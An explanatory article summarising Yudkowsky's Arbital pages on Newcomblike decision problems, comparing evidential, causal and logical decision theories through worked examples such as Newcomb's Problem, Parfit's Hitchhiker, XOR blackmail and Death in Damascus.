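# Arbital's pages on Newcomblike decision problems and logical decision theory

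## The pages and the three decision theories they compare

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will bring about. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is given the choice. They disagree about what "given the choice" means. The disagreement makes no difference in most everyday decisions, but it matters in Newcomblike problems, where your choice correlates with something it does not cause. In the best known of these, someone has already predicted your choice and set out money based on that prediction.

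Around 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, wrote most of a set of pages about Newcomblike decision problems on the website Arbital. The pages compare three approaches. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of theories under which you should choose as if you controlled the logical output of your decision algorithm. This output is the answer your way of deciding gives wherever it runs, including inside the head of someone predicting you. The pages argue that LDT is better than the other two.

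Arbital's founders wanted it to succeed Wikipedia. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) describes a site meant to combine a blog, a wiki and a social network around short explanations that readers could take in sequence. It never found enough users, and the project ended in 2017. In February 2025, the team behind LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, moved Arbital's public content to their own wiki. By then, nobody could open a new Arbital account, and pages loaded slowly, if at all. According to the team's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words of the site's content.

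The decision theory pages have changed little since. Yudkowsky last edited the page that defines Newcomblike problems on 3 August 2016 and LessWrong's *Fair problem class* on 12 January 2017. A few pages have been edited more recently, including LessWrong's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, which Yudkowsky edited on 26 May 2026. The root page, Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, offers separate introductions for economists, computer scientists, analytic philosophers and "everyone else". The last is a dialogue with an imaginary science journalist. The root page also recommends a formal paper on one version of LDT to people who prefer papers. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* has the fullest treatment of the philosophical dispute. It is labeled a draft at the start and still has notes such as "make actual graph" where the diagrams should be.

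### Newcomblike problems and voting

Yudkowsky calls a decision problem Newcomblike when your choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than the physical effects of your act. LessWrong's *Newcomblike decision problems* lists a few such routes: somebody may be predicting you, you may be dealing with a person very similar to yourself, or people with different genes may behave differently. Yudkowsky suggests that voting is the most realistic case, because a large electorate probably contains some people who think much as you do.

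Suppose about a hundred thousand people vote, and Kodos beats Kang by 50,833 to 50,220. You prefer Kang but stayed home. If you had voted, Kang would have had 50,221 votes and still lost. CDT counts consequences this way, one ballot at a time, and the result can look odd. If Kang wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each of the 8,001 Kang voters swung the election, but if Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000, no individual vote made any difference.

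Under LDT, you compare the benefit of your whole like-minded group voting with the effort it would take, because some of the other people who stayed at home did so for reasons like yours, and you are in effect deciding for all of them. Kang lost by 613 votes, so a like-minded group of 700 would have reversed the result. An evidential agent may also vote, since your voting is evidence that people like you vote too. But as LessWrong's *Rationality of voting in elections* points out, you have usually seen turnout figures from earlier elections, and your own vote adds little evidence to those.

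LDT does not imply that everybody should vote. The group may be too small, or the race too lopsided. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Your decision to vote at all might correlate with one set of people and your choice of candidate with a smaller one, and if only people who have heard of LDT count, the group is tiny. CDT does not always imply staying home, either. One reader objects in a comment under the page that a very small chance of casting the deciding vote can still justify voting when the stakes are large. A chance of one in 100,000 of settling an election worth $1 billion to the public is worth $10,000 to a voter who cares about everyone affected. So although the theories disagree about what a vote does, whether they disagree about going to the polls depends on the size of the group, the closeness of the race and the stakes.

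### Three ways to condition on a choice

Textbooks usually write the expected utility of an act *a* like this:

E[U | a] = Σᵢ U(oᵢ) · P(oᵢ | a)

Here the oᵢ are the possible outcomes, U(oᵢ) is how much you value each one, and P(oᵢ | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. This is the probability you would assign to oᵢ if you were told that you had done *a*. Taken literally, the textbook formula is EDT. Yudkowsky regards EDT as something of a historical accident that came from writing expected utility down in the most obvious way.

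CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. Philosophers often explain the change with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because Kennedy was shot and the sentence only asks you to revise your beliefs about who did it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a different claim, and anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone should reject it. To judge it you keep the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, change only that decision, and let events run forward. With O for "Oswald shot him" and K for "somebody else shot him", P(K | ¬O) is high while P(¬O □→ K) is low. The box-arrow □→ stands for the counterfactual "if it had been that..., it would have been that...", and the formula for CDT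 becomes:

E[U | a] = Σᵢ U(oᵢ) · P(a □→ oᵢ)

Many philosophers assume we know which counterfactuals are true. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* uses a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to compute them. You draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In one of Pearl's examples, the season affects both whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler can each wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. You learn something about the season if you see the sprinkler running, but not if you switch it on yourself, although the sidewalk still gets wet. Pearl writes such an intervention as do(X = x). To compute its results, you cut the arrows leading into X, set X to x, and leave every other rule in the model alone, so that only things downstream of X can change. CDT treats your act as an intervention.

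LDT moves the intervention from the act to the algorithm that produces it. The pages write the most general version, functional decision theory (FDT), as follows:

Q(s) = [ argmax over π in Π of Σᵢ U(oᵢ) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ oᵢ) ] (s)

The outcomes and utilities are as before. The new symbols are these:

- Q is the agent's decision algorithm, the whole calculation it is now running.
- s is what the agent currently observes.
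- π is a policy, a rule that says which act to take for each thing the agent might observe, and Π is the set of all such policies.
- ⌜Q = π⌝ is the proposition that, as a matter of logic, the algorithm's output is π.
- P(X ▷ oᵢ) is the probability of the outcome oᵢ on the supposition that the logical fact X holds.

The agent evaluates each policy by how things would turn out if its algorithm produced that policy. It picks the policy with the highest score (this is what "argmax" means) and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for its actual observation s. Nobody has a general method for calculating ▷.

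Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a special case that avoids this gap by assuming you already have a suitable causal graph. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds the output of the agent's algorithm to the graph as a separate node, with arrows to everything that depends on it, and then applies Pearl's do() to that node. Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which the agent scores whole policies by its prior beliefs, without explicit Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in the light of evidence) on what it observes. FDT takes the intervention on the algorithm's output from TDT and the choice among policies from UDT. When the agent sees nothing relevant before it acts, choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and TDT, UDT and FDT give the same answer.

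### Newcomb's Problem

Newcomblike problems are named after one that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives a version in which an alien called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and leaves. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in Box B, which is opaque, if it predicted that you would take only that box ("one-boxing"), and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both ("two-boxing"). Omega has run the experiment 67 times and has never been wrong.

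| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take two. If an evidential agent learned that it had taken only Box B, it would be 99% sure of the million, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it learned that it had taken both, there would be a 1% chance that Omega was wrong, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore takes one box, and with these prizes it would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%.

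A causal agent reasons that Omega has gone and the contents of Box B are fixed, so it uses the same probability that the box is full for both acts. In *Causal decision theories* Yudkowsky supposes that two thirds of people take one box, so the agent starts with a 2/3 probability that Box B is full. One-boxing then has an expected value of about $666,667, and two-boxing about $667,667. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so CDT takes both whatever the starting probability. Philosophers first developed the theory largely to defend this answer.

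The pages object that $667,667 is a bad estimate of what the agent will get, because someone who takes both boxes can expect $11,000 if Omega is 99% accurate. The error doesn't affect the choice when it adds equally to both options, but Yudkowsky describes a variant in which it costs the agent money. Winnings are taxed at 50% unless the agent pays a $900 fee. At a 2/3 chance of a full box, the fee appears to save more than $330,000 on average, so the causal agent takes both boxes and pays it. If Omega foresaw this, Box B is empty, and the agent ends up with $100 when it could have kept $500 by declining the fee.

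In TDT's graph, arrows run from your algorithm's output to both Omega's prediction and your act. A causal agent intervenes only on the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while a timeless agent intervenes on the output, which changes both. Setting the output to "one box" makes Box B 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives an expected $11,000. EDT gives the same figures and also recommends one box, but it uses only the correlation between act and prediction, whereas TDT also models what causes that correlation.

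### The toxoplasmosis dilemma

That difference appears when the correlation has another source. Toxoplasmosis is an infection that people can catch from cats, and some studies once suggested that it makes people fonder of them. In the dilemma, this effect is real, though the studies' results may not have held up. People in an experiment can choose to pet a kitten that is certain not to carry the parasite. Of those who pet it, 20% turn out to have the infection already, compared with 10% of those who don't. You are now in a similar experiment and must decide whether to pet the kitten. Petting it gives you 1,000 units of pleasure, and having the infection takes away 10,000,000.

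Under EDT, you would not pet the kitten, because learning that you had petted it would raise your chance of infection by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1,000,000 units against a gain of 1,000. Under CDT, you would pet it, because either you have the parasite or you don't, and this kitten can't give it to you. You would also pet it under LDT. The output of your algorithm doesn't affect whether you are infected, so with a different output you would miss the pleasure and be just as ill. LessWrong also describes an argument, known as the tickle defence, that leads an evidential agent to the same answer. On this argument, the urge to pet the kitten is itself the evidence of infection, and once you have noticed the urge, acting on it tells you nothing more.

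According to the pages, LDT has some trouble with this case. If the parasite makes you enjoy cats more, then petting the kitten is evidence of infection because it reveals something about your desires. FDT, however, assumes an agent that knows its own algorithm, including its utility function. Such an agent already knows how much it likes kittens and has drawn whatever conclusion follows about its health, so the correlation that makes the dilemma hard is gone before it chooses.

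Arbital's introduction for philosophers recovers a similar problem by imagining a mixed crowd of EDT and LDT agents. Omega tells them that, purely by chance, the types who refrain after hearing this announcement have a 10% infection rate and the types who pet have a 20% rate. An LDT agent reasons that if agents like it refrained, Omega would have announced different figures and nobody would be any healthier, so it pets the kitten. Most people want this answer, but the case is no longer the medical one, in which a person learns their desires by watching what they do. Yudkowsky grants that perfect self-knowledge is unrealistic for humans and that nobody has yet formalised LDT without it.

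### The standard reading

Many decision theorists treat Newcomb's Problem and the toxoplasmosis dilemma as versions of the same problem. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper said the same of an older case resembling the toxoplasmosis dilemma, in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do so tend to face revolts, though the act itself does not cause them. In all of these cases, one act is better news and the other has better effects. EDT recommends the first and CDT the second, and on the majority view CDT is right each time. On this view, the wealth of one-boxers doesn't count against CDT, since Omega has simply chosen to pay people for picking the act that is better news.

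Philosophers who wanted to take one box and also pet the kitten have tried to combine evidential and causal decision theory. Nozick once suggested a weighted average of the two theories' utilities. With the figures above and a 99% accurate Omega, no single weight leads to both choices, because one-boxing requires a weight of more than about 0.102% on the evidential utility and petting the kitten requires less than 0.1%.

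Yudkowsky replies that the problems differ in structure, as shown by what each theory's agents would commit to in advance. Before Omega makes its prediction, evidential and causal agents would both bind themselves to take one box, but neither would bind itself to leave the kitten alone. A causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes, because a promise made before the prediction causes Omega to fill Box B, while a choice made afterwards does not. Another reason not to treat the subject as a contest between EDT and CDT, according to the pages, is that both lose in some problems. In Transparent Newcomb's Problem, where you can see into Box B before you choose, both kinds of agent would take both boxes, so Omega leaves them with $1,000.

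## Problems in which both causal and evidential agents do badly

Newcomb's Problem alone gives little reason to adopt LDT. Evidential agents also take only Box B and usually get the million, so EDT is already good enough if you judge decision theories by how rich their followers get. The toxoplasmosis dilemma counts against EDT, but evidential theorists can respond with the tickle defence. Yudkowsky therefore relies on problems in which evidential agents also do badly, and in the two best known of these, causal agents do badly too.

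### Transparent Newcomb's Problem

In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, you can see into both boxes before you choose. Box A again holds $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in Box B if and only if it predicted that you would take only Box B if you saw that it was full.

The rule needs that last condition because your choice might depend on what you see. Suppose you would take both boxes if Box B were full, but only Box B if it were empty. If Omega tried to fill Box B for exactly those people who end up taking one box, it would be wrong about you whether it filled the box or not. Under the actual rule, Omega only has to predict what you would do if Box B were full. You would take both, so it leaves Box B empty. What you would do if Box B were empty doesn't affect the prediction, so anyone who finds it empty may as well take the $1,000.

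Omega must also be capable of error. If it were infallible, someone who saw a full box would know that they were going to take only that box, so asking what would happen if they took both would mean reasoning about something they knew to be impossible. Yudkowsky avoids this distraction by giving Omega a record of a couple of dozen correct games, or an accuracy of 99% but not 99.9%. Observers can check only the games in which the box was full, and in those everyone took only Box B. Some people who saw an empty box protested that they would have taken only Box B if it had been full, but judging by the games that observers can check, they were probably wrong.

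A causal agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as it does in Newcomb's Problem. This time an evidential agent does too. It can already see the money, so learning that it had taken one box would be no further good news about Box B. If it imagines learning that it had taken both, it concludes that Omega has made its first mistake. Each agent values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000. Omega foresees this, so these agents almost never see a full box.

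An LDT agent takes only Box B. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the two dispositions when Omega is right 99% of the time about both kinds of people. Someone who would take one box from a full pair sees the million 99% of the time, and otherwise finds Box B empty and takes the $1,000. Someone who would take both sees the million only when Omega makes a mistake:

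- One box if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes if full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent does this calculation even while it is looking at the million. It treats "what I do if Box B is full" and "what I do if Box B is empty" as two separate outputs of its algorithm. It learns from seeing the full box which output it is now choosing, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the box is empty. When it imagines taking both boxes, it therefore imagines that Omega predicted this and left Box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they feel some pull towards taking both, but point out that people who would do so will usually see an empty box.

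The rule also lets you use Box B to forecast other events. Suppose you have until the end of the day to choose, and you resolve to take one box if the stock market rises and both if it falls. If Box B is full, Omega expects the market to rise, and you can buy shares. Yudkowsky notes that such a forecast could be worth more than the million.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, may seem more relevant to rational choice than problems about Omega, an alien who hands out money for obscure reasons, because it involves a driver with a more familiar motive. You are stranded in the desert and will soon die of thirst when the driver stops. You are both entirely selfish, and you attach no value to keeping promises as such. The driver is extremely good at reading faces (in Yudkowsky's telling, he is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies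 facial expressions). He will take you to town if you can honestly say that you will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and give it to him when you arrive. He won't take you to small claims court if you don't pay, so he has to judge now whether you will.

A causal agent knows that once it is in town it will keep its money, because it will already be safe and nothing it does there could put it back in the desert. An evidential agent knows that it will refuse to pay too, because it will already see that it is in town, and paying would bring no further good news about its survival. Both tell the driver they will pay, but he sees that they are lying and leaves them to die.

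Suppose you value your life at $1,000,000, and the driver judges both payers and refusers correctly with probability *p*. A payer expects *p* × $999,000 and a refuser expects (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Being a payer is better whenever

*p* > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 50.03%.

At 99% accuracy, payers expect $989,010 and refusers $10,000. Both figures are $1,000 lower than in Transparent Newcomb's Problem, because the two problems have the same structure except that every outcome here is worth $1,000 less. Paying the driver corresponds to leaving Box A behind when Box B is full, and dying in the desert corresponds to finding Box B empty.

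Payers do better even if the driver isn't good at spotting liars, as long as people's intentions show a little. If he picked up 60% of payers and 59% of refusers, payers would expect $599,400 and refusers $590,000. A causal agent could do better only by learning to hide what it knew it would do.

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to presentation, since you picture losing $1,000 when you consider leaving a box behind but picture your death when you imagine being stranded in the desert. Refusing to pay also feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we should not put much trust in intuitions that shift so easily. But that also weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for LDT, because some people who think it rational to pay may really be thinking that it is decent.

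### Where TDT and UDT part

Timeless and updateless agents both pay the driver, but for different reasons. A timeless agent accepts that it is in town, then asks what would have happened if its algorithm had produced "refuse" for this situation. In its causal graph, that output also determines what the driver sees in its face, so it concludes that it would have died in the desert. An updateless agent compares whole policies using the beliefs it had at the outset, without updating on having reached town. It finds that "pay if I reach town" does best and sticks to that policy when it arrives. The same reasoning leads each agent to take one box in Transparent Newcomb's Problem.

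Updateless and timeless agents act differently in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. An updateless agent pays, because by its beliefs before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A timeless agent has already taken the result into account. It refuses, because no output of its algorithm would have made the coin land heads, so paying only costs it $100.

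LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* contrasts this problem with that of the hitchhiker, who benefits from being someone who pays. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to another possible version of you. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the version deciding whether to pay no longer believes that the other one exists. You can therefore accept the argument for paying the driver without accepting that you should pay Omega.

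### The termites letter

Only evidential agents do badly on the next problem. You own a large apartment complex and get a letter from someone known for honesty and for predicting what people will do. Termite damage would cost you about $1,000,000 to repair. The writer asks you to wire $1,000 and assures you that either your building has termites or the writer predicted that you would send the money, but not both.

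This version comes from Arbital's introduction for philosophers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already described a similar letter to a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market, with a possible scandal in place of the termites. The problem is also called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

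Suppose the writer's predictions are always right. If you learned that you had paid, you could infer that your building had no termites, so you would lose only $1,000. If you learned that you had refused, you could infer that you had termites and faced a $1,000,000 bill. An evidential agent therefore pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help here, because the agent would pay even if it knew its own desires perfectly.

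To see what paying achieves, suppose that 1% of buildings have termites and that the writer sends the letter whenever it would be true. The two policies then compare as follows:

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | Letter; lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter; lose $1,000,000 | No letter; lose nothing | $10,000 |

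Payers have termites just as often as refusers. They get the letter when their building is sound, while refusers get it when theirs is infested. Paying costs an extra $990 on average, and would cost extra unless termites were certain. A blackmailer who only wants money also has no reason to send refusers the letter.

Causal and logical agents both refuse to pay, though they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A causal agent with termites thinks it would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent with termites thinks the writer would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter. The agent would still have had termites, so it sees no point in paying.

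Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a more ordinary threat that works on both causal and evidential agents. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that publishes it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she has started the program, she can't stop it herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once it is running, causal and evidential agents pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, which is why she runs it. An FDT agent would refuse, so she normally doesn't run it against one.

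This result depends on a very accurate blackmailer. If 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, and an FDT agent refuses even when it holds her letter and knows she has made a mistake. If her error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and the same agent pays. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver only needs to predict slightly better than chance.

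### What evidential agents get wrong

In 1981 David Lewis argued that evidential agents arrange to get good news instead of good results, and that EDT therefore "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think Newcomb's Problem is a bad example. FDT agents also take one box there, and they can't be accused of choosing an act merely because it would be good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think the termites letter supports Lewis's charge better, and that a case of their own is stronger still because it needs no uncanny predictor.

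In their case, captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, red for tails and green for heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he sees a red light now.

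If John doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, this may be the second round with a rigged light, so the colour is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that paying lowers his estimate to about 86.7% in a version where the lights also vary in brightness, which avoids disputes about self-locating belief. An evidential agent who dreads torture enough therefore pays. But the captors torture payers exactly as often as anyone else. Paying the dollar only makes red lights more common, so each one is less alarming. Evidential agents object that causal agents don't end up rich, but they have no good answer to the same objection here.

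Isaacs and Levinstein are more lenient toward evidential agents who pay to avoid information. Suppose that in Newcomb's Problem the experimenters will show you what is in Box B unless you pay them $1. An evidential agent would take both boxes after looking, so it expects that if it looks, Box B will be empty. If it doesn't look, it will take only Box B and probably get the million, so it pays. Paying prevents a later choice that the agent already thinks is a mistake, whereas John's payment prevents nothing.

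But evidential agents would do better in all of these cases if they could fix their policy before seeing the evidence. A building owner who had to decide in advance how to answer such letters would see the same 1% chance of termites either way and choose to refuse. John would face the same 50% chance of torture whether or not he planned to pay. It is therefore unclear from these cases how much of EDT's poor performance comes from its use of correlations and how much from waiting for the evidence before deciding.

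### Binding your later self

Causal agents also have conflicts with their later selves. Suppose that at 7:00 a causal agent learns that Omega will arrive at 7:30, make its prediction and set out the boxes, and that the agent will choose at 8:00. At 7:00, the agent would pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to shoot it if it takes Box A, because this would cause Omega to fill Box B. By 8:00, Omega has gone. If somebody unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100, the agent accepts, because it can then take the extra $1,000 in Box A. It accepts even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left Box B empty. If Box B is empty and the agent paid $100 each time, it ends up with $800, but it would have had $1,000 if it had never hired the assistant.

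Behavioural economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and they usually see paying a dollar to flip a switch and then another dollar to flip it back as a sign of irrationality. An LDT agent doesn't need the assistant, because it would have left Box A behind anyway.

One response is to keep CDT and have agents bind themselves in advance whenever it would help. *Is CDT with precommitment enough* objects that humans mostly can't do this, because they can't fully move a future decision into the present. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that binding yourself also takes foresight and often money, while an FDT agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, without having to bind itself first.

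An agent that could rewrite its own code would not need an assistant. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent that gains this ability at 7:00. If Omega will base its prediction on a brain scan at 8:00, the agent rewrites itself to take one box, because the new code will affect the scan. If Omega scanned the agent's brain at 6:00, the agent rewrites itself to take both boxes, because it can no longer affect that scan. But Omega can work out from the 6:00 scan how the agent will rewrite itself, so it leaves Box B empty.

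The same cut-off applies if the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a selfish copy of itself. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The rewritten agent would cooperate with the copy if it was made after 7:00 and betray it if it was made earlier. Logical decision theorists call the new algorithm Son-of-CDT. It amounts to LDT for correlations that arise after 7:00 and CDT for those that arose before.

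Yudkowsky says a self-modifying AI that started with CDT would immediately replace it if it expected to face any Newcomblike problems. But the replacement would be Son-of-CDT, so a causal agent's own preferences wouldn't lead it to adopt LDT. He objects that Son-of-CDT splits rationality into two subjects, how to choose now and which algorithm to force on your future self, while under LDT the two have the same answer. He admits that this coherence isn't enough by itself, because an agent that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet would also choose its own theory, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before both "Causal" and "Logical".

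Causal theorists reply that wanting to have a disposition doesn't make it rational to act on it. If a billionaire gave a million dollars to everyone who sincerely believed the Earth was flat, you would have a good reason to want that belief but no more evidence for it. Similarly, a causal agent in the desert can wish it were the sort of agent that pays but still see nothing to gain from paying once it is in town. In a 2018 discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that it is rational to take both transparent boxes, although nearly everyone who irrationally takes one goes home with a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares report that two causal theorists, Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

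That position requires giving up a plausible principle from a 2021 post by Schwarz: if it is rational to choose a plan, it is rational to carry out each step when you come to it. Schwarz finds that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle. Some philosophers have argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This would excuse the causal agent that dies in the desert, but Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that we should probably reject it.

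Rejecting it doesn't commit you to LDT. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, you follow the plan you would have committed to when your life began, before anyone had predicted your choices. An agent that followed this theory would take one box in Newcomb's Problem and, by the same reasoning, pay Parfit's driver. It wouldn't need to ask what would happen if its algorithm had a different logical output, a question nobody yet has a general method for answering.

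## Death in Damascus and other problems with no stable choice

In the problems so far, a causal agent may end up poor or dead, but it always knows which act it prefers. In Death in Damascus, its preference can reverse each time it notices what it is about to do. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) bases the problem on an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

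In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book based on very reliable predictions made weeks earlier. The man dies if the book names the city he will be in tomorrow, and otherwise survives. If he decides to go to Aleppo, he has good reason to think the book names Aleppo, so he would rather stay in Damascus. If he decides to stay, he has equally good reason to leave.

### Three kinds of causal agent

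Yudkowsky's *Death in Damascus* supposes that Death is never wrong and first considers a causal agent that doesn't revise its beliefs while choosing. Before it met Death, this agent thought there was only a 0.01% chance that it would suddenly travel to Aleppo. It therefore thinks Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city and flees to Aleppo, expecting a 99.99% chance of survival. Its real chance is zero, because Death foresaw that it would flee.

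The mistake can cost the agent money. Suppose that when it chooses a city, it can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. The ticket looks like an excellent bet, so the agent buys it. Once the agent has set out for Aleppo and realises that it will die there, the seller can buy the ticket back for a cent and keep the other 99 cents.

One remedy is to let the agent notice which way it is leaning, update its beliefs and reconsider until it finds a self-ratifying choice, which is one that still looks best once you take into account that you are making it. This helps in the taxed version of Newcomb's Problem, where the agent loses half its winnings unless it pays a $900 fee. Arbital presents the problem as a choice among four buttons:

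| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 |
| Only Box B, no fee | $500,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes, pay fee | $1,000,100 | $100 |
| Only Box B, pay fee | $999,100 | −$900 |

As before, an agent that doesn't observe itself takes both boxes, pays the fee and ends up with $100 if Omega is infallible. A self-observing agent notices that it is about to take both boxes, concludes that Box B is empty and declines the fee, which leaves it with $500. It has no reason to reconsider, because two boxes still look better than one. But paying the fee is a mistake for a two-boxer only if Omega is more than 99.92% accurate. At 99% accuracy, a two-boxer who pays the fee expects $10,100, while one who declines it expects $5,500.

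In Death in Damascus, the same remedy leads to an endless loop. The agent leans toward fleeing, infers that going to Aleppo would be fatal, leans toward staying, infers that staying in Damascus would be fatal, and so on. Causal theorists often break the loop with a mixed choice, in which the agent leaves the decision to something like a coin toss. If the agent expects to stay with 50% probability, the two cities look equally dangerous and it has no reason to change its mind.

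Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory. When the two cities look equally dangerous, every other mixture looks as good as 50:50, so the theory needs an extra rule to make the agent settle on 50:50. An agent that sets out for Aleppo may also reconsider a moment later and turn back. The agent also still buys the ticket, because it thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving and so expects to gain 0.5 × $11 − $1 = $4.50. But Death has also foreseen how the coin will land, so the agent dies and loses its dollar. An evidential agent refuses the ticket, because it expects to die in either city, and goes wherever its last day will be more comfortable.

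Arbital's introduction for philosophers turns this into a general objection to CDT. We can check an agent's estimate against the world only for the act it performs, and in Newcomblike problems a causal agent often gets that estimate wrong. A causal theorist can reply that the 50% is only a way of comparing the two cities, and that the man fully expects to die. But this makes the purchase look stranger, since he is paying for a ticket he expects to be worthless. He would refuse it if someone offered it separately after he had settled on a city.

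A causal agent also accepts similar bets in problems that don't involve Death. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which a causal agent knowingly accepts a bet that loses money on average, and extends it to a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

### Deliberating until there is a tie

The loop is the easiest of these problems for causal theorists to answer. It arises because, as soon as fleeing looks better, the man becomes certain that he will flee. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model, an agent only becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the better-looking option, and then reassesses. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that if the man's confidence changes continuously this way, it settles where neither city looks better, without swinging back and forth.

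*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives an example in which the man values his life at $1,000 and must pay $1 to flee. He starts out 90% confident that he will stay, so staying looks worth $100 and fleeing $899. That makes him more inclined to flee, which makes him more worried that Death will be in Aleppo. His confidence that he will stay settles at 50.05%, where both options are worth $499.50.

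Causal theorists disagree about what he should do next. William Harper once proposed that he adopt the matching mixture and let chance decide. In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Harper reports Gibbard's objection that such a mixture is only weakly self-ratifying, meaning that someone who knows they have adopted it will think either city, or any other mixture, would do just as well.

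James Joyce reaches the tie differently. His rule is that you shouldn't act on your estimates until they include all the relevant evidence you can get without giving anything up, including evidence from your own leanings. Once you have taken those into account, you may choose either city. Armendt thinks you don't have to reach the tie. In his view, CDT gives the right advice for whatever you believe at each moment, and advice that changes with new information isn't faulty. He suggests that in practice you can "just pick".

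The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives bad advice in a similar problem with no predictor. In Joyce's version, you are aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but makes them miss, while everyone else always hits. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. With a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so at first you want to shoot.

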